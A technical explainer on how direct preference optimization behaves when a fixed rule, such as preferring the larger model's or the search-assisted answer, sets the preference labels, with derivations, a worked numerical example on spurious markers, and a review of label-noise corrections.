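# What DPO learns when a rule, not a judge, picks the preferred answer

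## Preference pairs, DPO and labels set by a rule

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* to replace a longer procedure based on reinforcement learning. They had in mind labels from a person who reads both answers and says which is better. Developers now often use a script that labels the answers without anyone reading them, following a rule set in advance, such as preferring the larger model's answer or the answer written with a search tool.

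Such labels take little work to produce, but they depend only on where an answer came from, and the developer wants the model to learn something like correctness. Whether labels about origin can teach correctness depends partly on the mathematics of DPO, which is short enough to go through in full.

### The loss, term by term

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".

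To turn pairs into a training signal, Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer with a reward one point higher has a 73% chance, and three points higher gives it a 95% chance. This means the model allows for labellers who make mistakes, mostly on close calls. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probabilities.

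The older procedure fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to earn high reward while staying close to where it started. "Close" means a penalty: β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This trade-off has a known best solution, in which the ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around to express the reward through the model:

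$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

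Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy against which the loss measures changes in the policy. It is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting the reference policy to the chosen answers, so that it starts closer to the text in the pairs.

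The β-weighted log ratio $\hat r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The function σ converts the margin into a probability of the observed label, the logarithm penalises low probabilities, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset.

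Some numbers help. At the first step the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair costs log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a chosen answer and halves that of its rejected partner. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the loss has fallen only to 0.63. For the margin to imply a 90% probability of the label, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must rise by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. That is 81 at β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1, which is the sense in which a smaller β allows larger changes. (3.5 billion is less drastic than it sounds. Spread over a 300-token answer, it comes to about 8% per token.)

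Each gradient step pushes the log probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. It weights each pair by $\sigma$ of the negative margin. This weight is one half for every pair at the start, drops towards zero once the policy ranks a pair firmly in the labelled order, and approaches one if the policy ranks it firmly the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight can make the model's output degenerate.

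### What the loss leaves out

The DPO loss takes a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer is "chosen". It doesn't take in the reason for the preference or its strength. For example, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) places each answer on a five-point scale from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance. It records the gap between the two answers for inspection, but a pair four steps apart enters the loss in the same form as a pair one step apart.

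Two datasets with the same pairs and labels therefore produce the same training, whether an expert or a script wrote the labels. Any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones can lower the loss, including features we don't want the policy to learn. The derivation above assumed a labeller whose choices track a hidden reward, but the algebra still works without one, and the policy still fits some reward.

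### Who or what sets the label

A judgment label comes from a person or model that read and weighed the two answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical current recipe. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from their own model, had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, score most of them from 1 to 10 on qualities such as correctness and depth, and paired the highest scorer with the lowest. But length and formatting often sway judge models, as Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

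A procedural label is set by a fixed rule, without anyone comparing the two answers. One reason to use such labels is to save money. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the GPT-4o judgments used for Tülu 3, a leading open model, cost roughly $10,000, and shows how to build a replacement dataset without a judge.

Procedural labels come from two kinds of rule. A source rule depends only on how each answer was produced, such as which model wrote it, with which tool and under which instructions. A content rule computes the label from the answers themselves, for example by preferring the answer that passes a checker. If the two texts were swapped, so that each source appeared to have produced the other's answer, a source rule would choose the text it had previously rejected, while a content rule would still choose the same text. A developer using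 a source rule can assign the labels before either answer exists.

### Source rules in use

The best-known source rule prefers the answer from the larger model. Geng and colleagues took chosen answers from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and rejected answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They admit that the rule is noisy, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. They relied on the delta, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, and expected it to favor the chosen answer often enough.

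The Allen Institute for AI has since used the rule to train a full-scale family of open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the family's technical report, the reasoning model's preference data covers 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected ones, both with thinking traces on. For the chat model, the team used the same two models with thinking off and mixed in pairs labelled by a GPT judge. The team used the rule partly because of cost and partly because a judge pipeline needs a varied pool of models to choose among, and few open models produced thinking traces at the time.

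*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) is unusually explicit about what such a rule assumes. Its method adapts a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten samples by treating that person's text as preferred to anything the model writes. Shaikh and colleagues justify this ranking by arguing that the person is the expert on their own preferences, and so earns at least as much reward in expectation as any model. This argument is about averages, but the rule applies it to every pair. The method also ranks later versions of the model above earlier ones. Shaikh and colleagues say they have no guarantee that later versions are better, but they observed that their models tended to improve.

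Other teams prefer a dataset's reference answer, often called the gold answer, to the model's own attempt. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, do this in rounds with a loss much like DPO's, and the newly trained model supplies the rejected answers for the next round. In one of their example pairs, the prompt is about how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The dataset's answer names buses, with a caveat that it lacks current data, and the model's answer puts car travel at 55%. The rule labels the dataset's answer "chosen" without anyone having to check how people in Southampton commute.

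*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used another source rule, based on retrieval, to try to reduce a model's factual errors in biographies. Llama-2 7B wrote biographies with and without a retriever, a component that fetches relevant passages of text, and the rule labelled the assisted version chosen. The assisted biographies were more accurate on average, but the model trained to prefer them became less accurate.

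Finally, a developer can prefer answers written with a principle in the prompt to answers written without it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) give GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model than the one in training, about ten first-person statements of character, such as a fondness for gentle teasing, and tell it to answer accordingly. Its answers are the chosen ones, and the rejected ones come from the model in training, which answers the same prompts without those instructions. The chosen and rejected answers therefore differ in which model wrote them as well as in the instructions, so the labels can't be used to tell "in character" from "sounds like GLM".

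An earlier method, *RLCD* (2023), avoids that confusion by having one model write both answers, one under a prompt that encourages the desired trait and the other under a prompt that discourages it. It labels the encouraged answer as preferred without scoring either one, then trains a reward model instead of using DPO. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the encouraged answer need not be the better one, because models follow instructions imperfectly and sampling is random. Its own method adds a score from the model itself, so it again relies partly on judgment.

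The source of the chosen answers can matter even when two rules have the same purpose. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of chosen answer for training a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests: refusals written by a human, and refusals the model itself wrote when prompted to refuse. In both cases the rejected answer was the model's ordinary response. Preferring the human refusals also trained the model to write like somebody else. Those refusals were highly improbable under the model, and training towards them inflated the refusal rate and caused what the team calls catastrophic forgetting, a loss of earlier abilities. The model's own refusals taught it to refuse without those side effects, so the team kept them.

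### Rules that read the answers

*Q-Reflector* (2026) uses a content rule. The model looks at screenshots from before and after an action on a computer and gives a verdict. An answer can be chosen if its verdict matches an audited label and rejected if its verdict is the opposite. Both answers come from the same model, so there is no second author to imitate. The rule checks only the final verdict, though, and the team notes that a correct verdict can follow a wrong explanation. Lin and colleagues also tried a content rule on their biographies, using an automatic factuality score to pick the chosen and rejected answers from the model's own samples.

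Lyu and Rahmani's scheme comes close to using a judge. A language model fills in a fixed form with details such as the prompt's topic, whether the prompt requests a specific method, and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turn the form into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts sets the label. The label still seems to count as procedural, because the model reads both answers but is never asked which is better. However, if the model misreads an answer, the label will be wrong even if the rules are sound.

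Content rules can also leave examples unlabeled. Lyu and Rahmani drop a pair if both answers earn the same verdict, and *Q-Reflector* drops a prompt if it lacks an eligible answer on either side. A source rule gives every pair the same kind of label, even ties, meaning pairs whose answers are equal in the quality the developer cares about.

### The intended property and its markers

The intended property is what the rule's designer wants the model to learn, which is correctness for the retrieval rule and good character for the constitution. A marker is any other feature that helps tell the two sources apart, such as headings, stock phrases or length.

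Curci and colleagues draw nearly the same line, between features the policy should learn to prefer and spurious ones to which it should stay indifferent. They also give a way to measure a marker's strength. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if not, and imagine guessing the label from that feature alone, tossing a coin if the answers match. The guesser's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big).$$

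If the two sources write independently, a feature that is more common on the chosen side predicts the label with an accuracy of one half plus half the gap between the sources' rates of using it. For example, if the chosen source uses headings in 80% of its answers and the rejected source in 30%, headings alone predict the label 75% of the time. A harmless feature predicts the label 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

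Data cleaning can also introduce markers, even when the writers don't. The *Olmo 3* team filtered the chosen answers for text that gives away another model's identity but left the rejected answers unfiltered, reasoning that a faulty rejected answer may provide a useful contrast. Mentions of other AI developers therefore probably remain mostly in the rejected answers. In this case, the team would presumably be glad for the model to learn the marker.

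Curci and colleagues list length as spurious, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes discarding pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. In *Olmo 3*, both kinds of label favoured long answers. Before filtering, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by more than 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and by more than 564 in a fifth of the size-rule pairs. For chat prompts, the team capped the difference at 100 tokens. This made answers more concise and easier to use, but at that stage of training it lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, where working at length helps.

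A biography can be longer because it covers ten more true facts or because it repeats itself. To the extent that the extra words carry the intended property, length is a by-product of quality, and the rest of the length difference is a marker. A token count cannot separate the two, and deleting every pair with a large length gap removes some of both.

### A running example

For example, a model with a search tool can answer each factual question in a collection twice, first after searching and reading the results, then without the tool. The rule labels the first answer chosen and the second rejected. The policy trains on the questions and finished answers and never receives the search results.

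The rule prefers the answer a model writes with search to the one it writes without. It is meant to select for correctness, which is reasonable, since a model that can look things up should be right more often. The same model writes both answers, which removes differences of model size and family and leaves only the effects of searching. Assisted answers may be more accurate, but they may also be longer, name their sources, give exact dates and open with "according to", while the unassisted ones hedge. Sometimes the search turns up a bad page and the chosen answer is the wrong one. On an easy question, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, the model says 100 °C both times, and the rule prefers the assisted answer even though it adds only the name of a website.

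## What a rule about sources asks the model to learn

Source labels depend only on where each answer came from, so we can calculate what DPO would produce from them if training went perfectly. The same calculation applies to both the larger-model rule and the search rule.

### From origin to reward

Let $P$ be the source of the chosen answers and $Q$ the source of the rejected answers. For a given prompt, $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities that each source produces the answer $y$. In the search example, $P$ is the model with its search tool and $Q$ is the same model without it.

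Suppose someone shuffles a pair and hides the label. Either $P$ wrote $y_1$ and $Q$ wrote $y_2$, or the other way round. If the sources write independently, the first case has probability $P(y_1)Q(y_2)$ and the second $Q(y_1)P(y_2)$. The probability that $y_1$ is the chosen answer is therefore

$$\frac{P(y_1)\,Q(y_2)}{P(y_1)\,Q(y_2) + Q(y_1)\,P(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(y_1)}{Q(y_1)} - \log\frac{P(y_2)}{Q(y_2)}\right).$$

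The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log P/Q$ in place of the reward. The density ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer is under the chosen source than under the rejected one. An answer ten times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$ has a reward of log 10, or about 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm). *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation for pairs labelled purely by source.

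Bradley–Terry is a debatable model of human judges, but it describes these labels exactly as long as the sources' answers are independent given the prompt. Two separate runs of a model meet this condition. A pipeline that makes the rejected answer by damaging the chosen one doesn't, because the rejected answer then depends on the chosen one. Dropping every pair with a large difference in length doesn't change the label probabilities in the remaining pairs, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same number, one if the pair is kept and zero if it is dropped. An ideal learner could still pick up the sources' different length habits from the smaller differences that remain.

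The ideal policy follows directly. DPO sets the probability of a label to $\sigma$ of the margin, so the loss is lowest when the margin of every pair equals the difference in log density ratios. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach the same formula by minimising the loss directly, and stress that their proof doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. But it does assume that the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, which implies Bradley–Terry by the calculation above. A judge's labels usually violate independence, because whether a judge picks an answer depends on the answer it is compared with. There is no such formula for preferences in general. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's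 optimum is unique but defined only implicitly, by an equation that depends on how often each answer appears in the pairs.

### A detector of origin

Statisticians often need the ratio between two distributions that they can sample from but can't write down. A standard method is to train a logistic classifier to tell samples of one from samples of the other, then compute the ratio from its scores. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) recasts DPO as this kind of ratio estimation, where the ratio is the odds that a pair's label would be reversed. When the source of each response determines the label, the policy is a classifier of source, and the implicit reward is its score.

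*SPACE* (2025), a method for training a model against its own earlier answers, makes the corresponding calculation for single answers. If a pool holds μ model-written answers for each human one, the probability that an answer $y$ is human-written is $P(y)/(P(y) + \mu Q(y))$. For a fixed μ, this probability also depends only on the density ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$.

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) argue that a reward model trained on a person's choices recovers that person's "implicit preference distribution", in which better-liked answers have proportionally higher probability. In a toy test with about 33,000 simulated comparisons, a small network recovered a distribution of this kind with two peaks. If a source rule picked the preferred answers instead of a person, the network would recover $P/Q$, rescaled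 to sum to one.

Won and colleagues interpret a ratio between two policies as information, meaning some property of the text such that conditioning the old policy on it gives the new one. Their examples are desirable properties, such as mathematical correctness and safety. But they prove that such a property exists for any two policies that give every text a nonzero probability, so its existence isn't evidence that anyone wants it. The property might be correctness, sounding like the search tool, or some mixture that has no name.

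The density ratio can still track quality. *Dr. SoW* (2024) uses the ratio of a stronger model to a weaker one as a reward function for labelling preference data. Across 221 model pairs, the reward function scored better on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, when the gap in alignment between the two models was larger. The paper recommends taking both models from the same family, which presumably keeps some differences in house style out of the ratio. The stronger model is also supposed to be better on every dimension people care about, a condition that would be hard for a search tool to meet.

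### Copying the chosen source, and overshooting it

If β is 1 and the reference policy is $Q$, the formula reduces to $Q \times P/Q = P$. The ideal policy is then a copy of the chosen source, reproducing both its strengths and its mannerisms as often as they occur in the source.

Chen and colleagues, whose rule picks the dataset's answer over the model's own, prove a version of this for each round of their training. The next model is proportional to the current model times (data/current model)^(1/λ), where λ corresponds to β. They also show that training stops changing the model once its answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. At that point the density ratio is 1 everywhere, and the labels are effectively random. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) therefore classifies the method as imitation learning.

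But developers usually set β well below 1. Won and colleagues use values from 0.02 to 0.2 in their language-model experiments. If the reference is $Q$, the target is $P^2/Q$ at β = 0.5 and $P^{10}/Q^9$ at β = 0.1. These targets overshoot $P$, exaggerating whatever distinguishes it from $Q$. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to give much better answers than the chosen ones. Their formula supports this when β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, but at smaller β it allows the policy to surpass the chosen source, in correctness as well as in mannerisms.

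The target also depends on the reference policy. If a developer first fits the reference policy to the chosen answers, as Rafailov and colleagues advise in some cases, the reference is roughly $P$. The target is then $P \times (P/Q)^{1/\beta}$, which overshoots $P$ at every β. Won and colleagues tested this setup on an artificial problem with 32 possible answers. They drew chosen answers from the reference policy and rejected ones from a second distribution, and labelled the pairs by source alone. DPO converged on the predicted target and came closer to it than four rival losses.

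DPO can be expected to lower the probability of the chosen answers when they are sampled from $P$ and the policy starts at $P$, though this fall often worries people who train with it. No distribution gives samples from $P$ a higher average log probability than $P$ itself does, so training can only lower that average. Won and colleagues observed such a fall when training Mistral 7B on two instruction-following datasets, though they attribute it to preferences that spread the policy over a wider range of answers.

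### The search example in numbers

Suppose that on each question the assisted source $P$ is right 90% of the time and uses a stock phrase, say "according to", 80% of the time. The unassisted source $Q$ is right 60% of the time and uses the phrase 2% of the time. Within each source the two features are independent, so knowing that an answer has the phrase tells you nothing more about whether it is right. If nothing else about the answers differs, there are four kinds:

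| Answer | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | $P/Q$ | Reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the phrase | 72% | 1.2% | 60 | 4.09 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 8% | 0.8% | 10 | 2.30 |
| Right, without the phrase | 18% | 58.8% | 0.31 | −1.18 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 2% | 39.2% | 0.05 | −2.98 |

An answer gains log 6, or 1.79 nats, for being right and log 196, or 5.28 nats, for containing the phrase. The two gains are additive, so a wrong answer with the phrase beats a right answer without it by 3.49 nats, which is a 97% preference.

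Judged by the rule, the labels contain no mistakes. About one pair in twenty contains a wrong answer with the phrase and a right answer without it, and in 97% of those pairs the wrong answer came from the search tool. The rule rewards evidence of origin, and the phrase is much better evidence of origin than correctness is. The phrase alone predicts the label 89% of the time and correctness alone 65%, by the measure that Curci and colleagues use for spurious features.

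If both sources always answer an easy question correctly, correctness has a density ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the reward, but the phrase still adds 5.28 nats. When the sources tie on the intended property, the policy therefore learns only the markers.

### Two learners, one set of labels

No dataset is large enough to estimate $P/Q$ answer by answer, because any given long answer appears at most once. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO gives no signal about answers the data don't cover. But a real network uses the same parameters for all answers, so training also shifts the probabilities of unseen answers, through features they share with the training texts. How those probabilities shift depends on which features the network can represent.

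The text of an answer shows whether it contains the phrase, but often doesn't show whether it is correct. If the policy has not learned when a minor treaty was signed, it has no basis for ranking "1743" above "1748" or the reverse.

Two learners are trained to the optimum at β = 1 with $Q$ as the reference policy. The first can represent both correctness and the phrase, so it fits the density ratio exactly and becomes $P$, which is right 90% of the time and uses the phrase 80% of the time. The second can represent only the phrase. Its best fit gives every answer with the phrase a reward of log 40 and every other answer a reward of log 0.2. This raises its use of the phrase to 80% but doesn't change the rest of its behavior, so it is still right 60% of the time.

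A third learner is the one the developer had in mind. It responds to correctness and ignores the phrase:

| What the learner responds to | DPO loss | Labels predicted | Right | Uses the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.693 | 50% | 60% | 2% |
| Correctness only | 0.574 | 65% | 90% | 2% |
| The phrase only | 0.172 | 89% | 60% | 80% |
| Both | 0.145 | 92% | 90% | 80% |

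The learner the developer wants fits the labels worst of the three. The learner that has gained no accuracy achieves 95% of the possible reduction in loss. On a fresh set of pairs labelled by the same rule, it predicts 89% of the labels, compared with 92% for the fully capable learner. A developer watching the usual training curves could easily overlook that gap. Telling the two apart with confidence requires checking whether the answers are right.

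Reducing β widens the difference in accuracy between the two learners. At β = 0.5, the learner that represents both features is right 98% of the time, more often than the source it learned from, while the learner that represents only the phrase is still right 60% of the time. Both now use the phrase in more than 99% of their answers.

The second learner is misspecified, in the statistical sense that the truth lies outside what the model can express. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then learns the closest reward the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. This does little harm here, because the phrase and correctness are independent and the learner learns only half of the rule.

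Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which DPO can lower a policy's average reward below its starting value, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the true rewards. The case has three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first answer more probable and the second, which is the best, less probable. If most pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the number to fit them, and the policy then favors the second-best answer over the best.

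The search example behaves similarly once the features are no longer independent. The learner that sees only the phrase takes on the accuracy the reference policy already has when it uses the phrase. Suppose the reference policy is still right 60% of the time overall but 90% of the time when it writes "according to". Promoting the phrase then raises accuracy to about 84%, and the developer may conclude that the rule taught correctness. If the reference policy is right only 30% of the time when it writes the phrase, perhaps because it often adds the phrase to guesses, accuracy falls to about 36%.

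Even a model that can represent correctness can become less accurate through training if the reference policy differs from $Q$. Suppose another model, trained on the same pairs, also starts out right 60% of the time but uses the phrase in 10% of its wrong answers and 0.1% of its right ones. With the rewards in the first table, fitted perfectly at β = 1, it ends up right about 34% of the time. Its wrong answers with the phrase gain more probability than its right answers without it, because the rewards imply a 97% preference for the former.

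### Where the formula stops being a guide

If $Q$ never used the phrase, any answer containing it would have an infinite density ratio, and so an infinite reward. Dumoulin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every pair of answers, in either order, has some chance of appearing. Won and colleagues assume that every policy gives every text some probability, which is technically true of language models, but small differences compound over a long answer. If each token is on average 5% more probable under $P$ than under $Q$, a 300-token answer is about two million times more probable under $P$. The labels are then almost deterministic, and some combination of features will separate the training pairs perfectly.

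Without overlap, the loss has no finite optimum because it keeps falling as the margins grow, and β only slows their growth. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss over a linear one partly because its exponentially shrinking tail discourages extreme values, but it sets no limit on them. Dumoulin and colleagues note that Azar and colleagues designed IPO, a variant with a squared loss, for deterministic preferences of this kind.

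A policy can reach a perfect loss and still be unlikely to write the chosen answer. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a policy minimises the loss on a pair if it gives the rejected answer probability 0 and the chosen one only 0.1. The remaining 0.9 can go to any other answers, including ones that neither source would write.

Even with plenty of overlap, the formula doesn't predict the result of a real run. At β = 0.1 with reference $Q$, the optimal policy for a learner that represents both features gives one wrong answer in about 90 million, even though the source it learned from is wrong a tenth of the time. Kim and colleagues observe that DPO often misses its optimum because models have limited capacity and optimisation is imperfect. Real runs end with the policy somewhere between the reference and the target. How much of each feature the policy has learned by then depends on how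 fast it learns each one. At the first step it learns the phrase faster, because the phrase separates chosen from rejected answers by 78 percentage points and correctness separates them by only 30.

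## Treating the rule as a noisy judge: what label-noise theory covers

A developer might hope that the search rule's mistakes average out. On this view, the rule is a usually reliable judge of correctness, and the pairs where a bad web page misled the model are ordinary labeling errors. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant version of DPO, cites studies that found noise levels of 20–40% in preference data from human and model judges alike. If DPO can cope with that much error, it might cope with a rule that errs less often. Statisticians have studied learning from wrong labels since the 1980s, and their results are encouraging if the errors meet certain conditions.

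### Kinds of label noise

The basic model, random flip noise, comes from Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). The learner receives each example intact, but its yes-or-no label is flipped with probability ε. Each flip is independent of the other flips and of what the example contains. Angluin and Laird illustrate the model with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches, which sometimes miss a hidden stash.

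They proved that a learner can simply pick the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels, provided ε is below one half and there are enough examples. A hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction $d$ of cases disagrees with a noisy label with probability

$$\varepsilon + d\,(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

The true hypothesis has $d = 0$, so it has the lowest expected disagreement. Its lead is proportional to 1 − 2ε, a factor that appears in nearly every later result, and vanishes at ε = ½. Angluin and Laird say the model suits settings where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and "a separate, noisy one" labels them. They contrast it with errors placed by an adversary. Learning from adversarial errors generally fails once the error rate reaches the inaccuracy allowed in the learned hypothesis.

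*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) allows a different flip rate for each class, so a true "yes" might become "no" more often than the reverse. This is called class-conditional noise, and the two rates must sum to less than one. In preference data, the classes are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better".

In instance-dependent noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary with the example. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the best possible classifier stays the same under such noise if the flip probability is below one half for every example, not just on average. The paper also assumes that the learner can represent a rich enough set of classifiers.

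Even then, the labels reliably preserve only the direction of each preference. Suppose a careful judge would prefer one answer 95% of the time in one pair and 80% of the time in another. If noise flips the first pair's label 30% of the time and the second's 5% of the time, the labels will favor those answers 68% and 77% of the time, so the weaker preference will look stronger. This matters for DPO because its loss fits the strength of preferences as well as their direction.

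### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a careful judge would prefer the first answer with probability $p$, and random flips then reverse a fraction ε of the labels. The label favors the first answer with probability

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

When ε is below one half, $q$ exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does, so every pair keeps its preferred order. But $q$ always lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the log-odds learned from the labels can't exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the formula for $q$ with a separate flip rate in each direction, which makes the cap differ by direction.

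If we count every disagreement as a flip, a size rule that agrees with a judge on 80.5% of pairs has a flip rate of ε = 0.195. This caps the log-odds in the labels at 1.42 nats. True preferences of 1, 3 and 5 nats appear in the labels as 0.58, 1.24 and 1.39 nats, so strong preferences become hard to tell apart. At β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one can still rise about 1.4 million-fold under this cap.

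Label flips also make reward gaps inconsistent. If A beats B by 1 nat and B beats C by 1 nat, the noisy labels imply gaps of 0.58 nats each, or 1.16 in total, but a direct comparison of A and C implies only 1.01. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons exactly, so DPO has to compromise even with unlimited data.

### Two corrected losses

Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$. The loss with the label reversed is then $\ell(-m)$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways to allow for flips. One is conservative DPO, which they credit to Mitchell:

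$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε. For a single pair, its loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.42 nats at ε = 0.195. If the margin grows beyond that, training reduces it. The loss is biased because its average over random label flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels.

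Their own method, robust DPO, adapts a correction that Natarajan and colleagues devised for classifiers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaging this loss over the possible label flip shows why it works. Let $m$ be the margin under the true label. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the loss is as written. With probability ε the label is wrong, and $m$ and $-m$ trade places. In the average, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, leaving $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)$, which equals $\ell(m)$. So on average the policy trains on the clean loss, even though the labels are noisy.

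Conservative and robust DPO weight a single pair very differently. At ε = 0.195 and a margin of zero, the pair's gradient weight is 0.305 in conservative DPO and 0.82 in robust DPO, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. As the margin grows, the weight in robust DPO never falls below 0.32, so the loss on the pair keeps falling, and only opposite labels on similar pairs can stop the policy from widening the margin further.

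The guarantee for robust DPO assumes that all pairs have the same flip rate ε, below one half, regardless of what the answers contain, and that the learner knows this rate. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. The guarantee also assumes that the preferences follow Bradley–Terry before the flips. Bounding the final policy's loss of reward further requires a log-linear policy and a starting model whose answers cover the relevant features well. Under these conditions, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or 2.7 times as many at ε = 0.195 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

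Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs to write positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO had a mean reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 when the labels were clean. Robust DPO also reached 0.99 despite the reversed labels, while conservative DPO reached 0.83, which was worse than making no correction.

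### DPO under noisy labels since 2025

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies ordinary DPO and two related losses after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to practice than training to the optimum. In their theory, the error on new pairs stays near zero at almost any flip rate ε below one half, if there are enough examples and the two classes form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's internal representation. As the clusters spread out or the flip rate approaches one half, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

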